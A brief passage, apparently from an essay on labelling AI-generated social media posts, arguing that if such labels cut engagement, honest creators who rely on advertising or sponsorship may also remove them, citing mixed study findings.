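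The argument weakens if honest posters also start removing marks. Some studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that AI labels reduce the attention a post gets, while another, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found no effect on engagement. If labels reduce views, people who earn their living from advertising or sponsorship will have a reason to avoid them, and fewer marks will remain on ordinary posts too.
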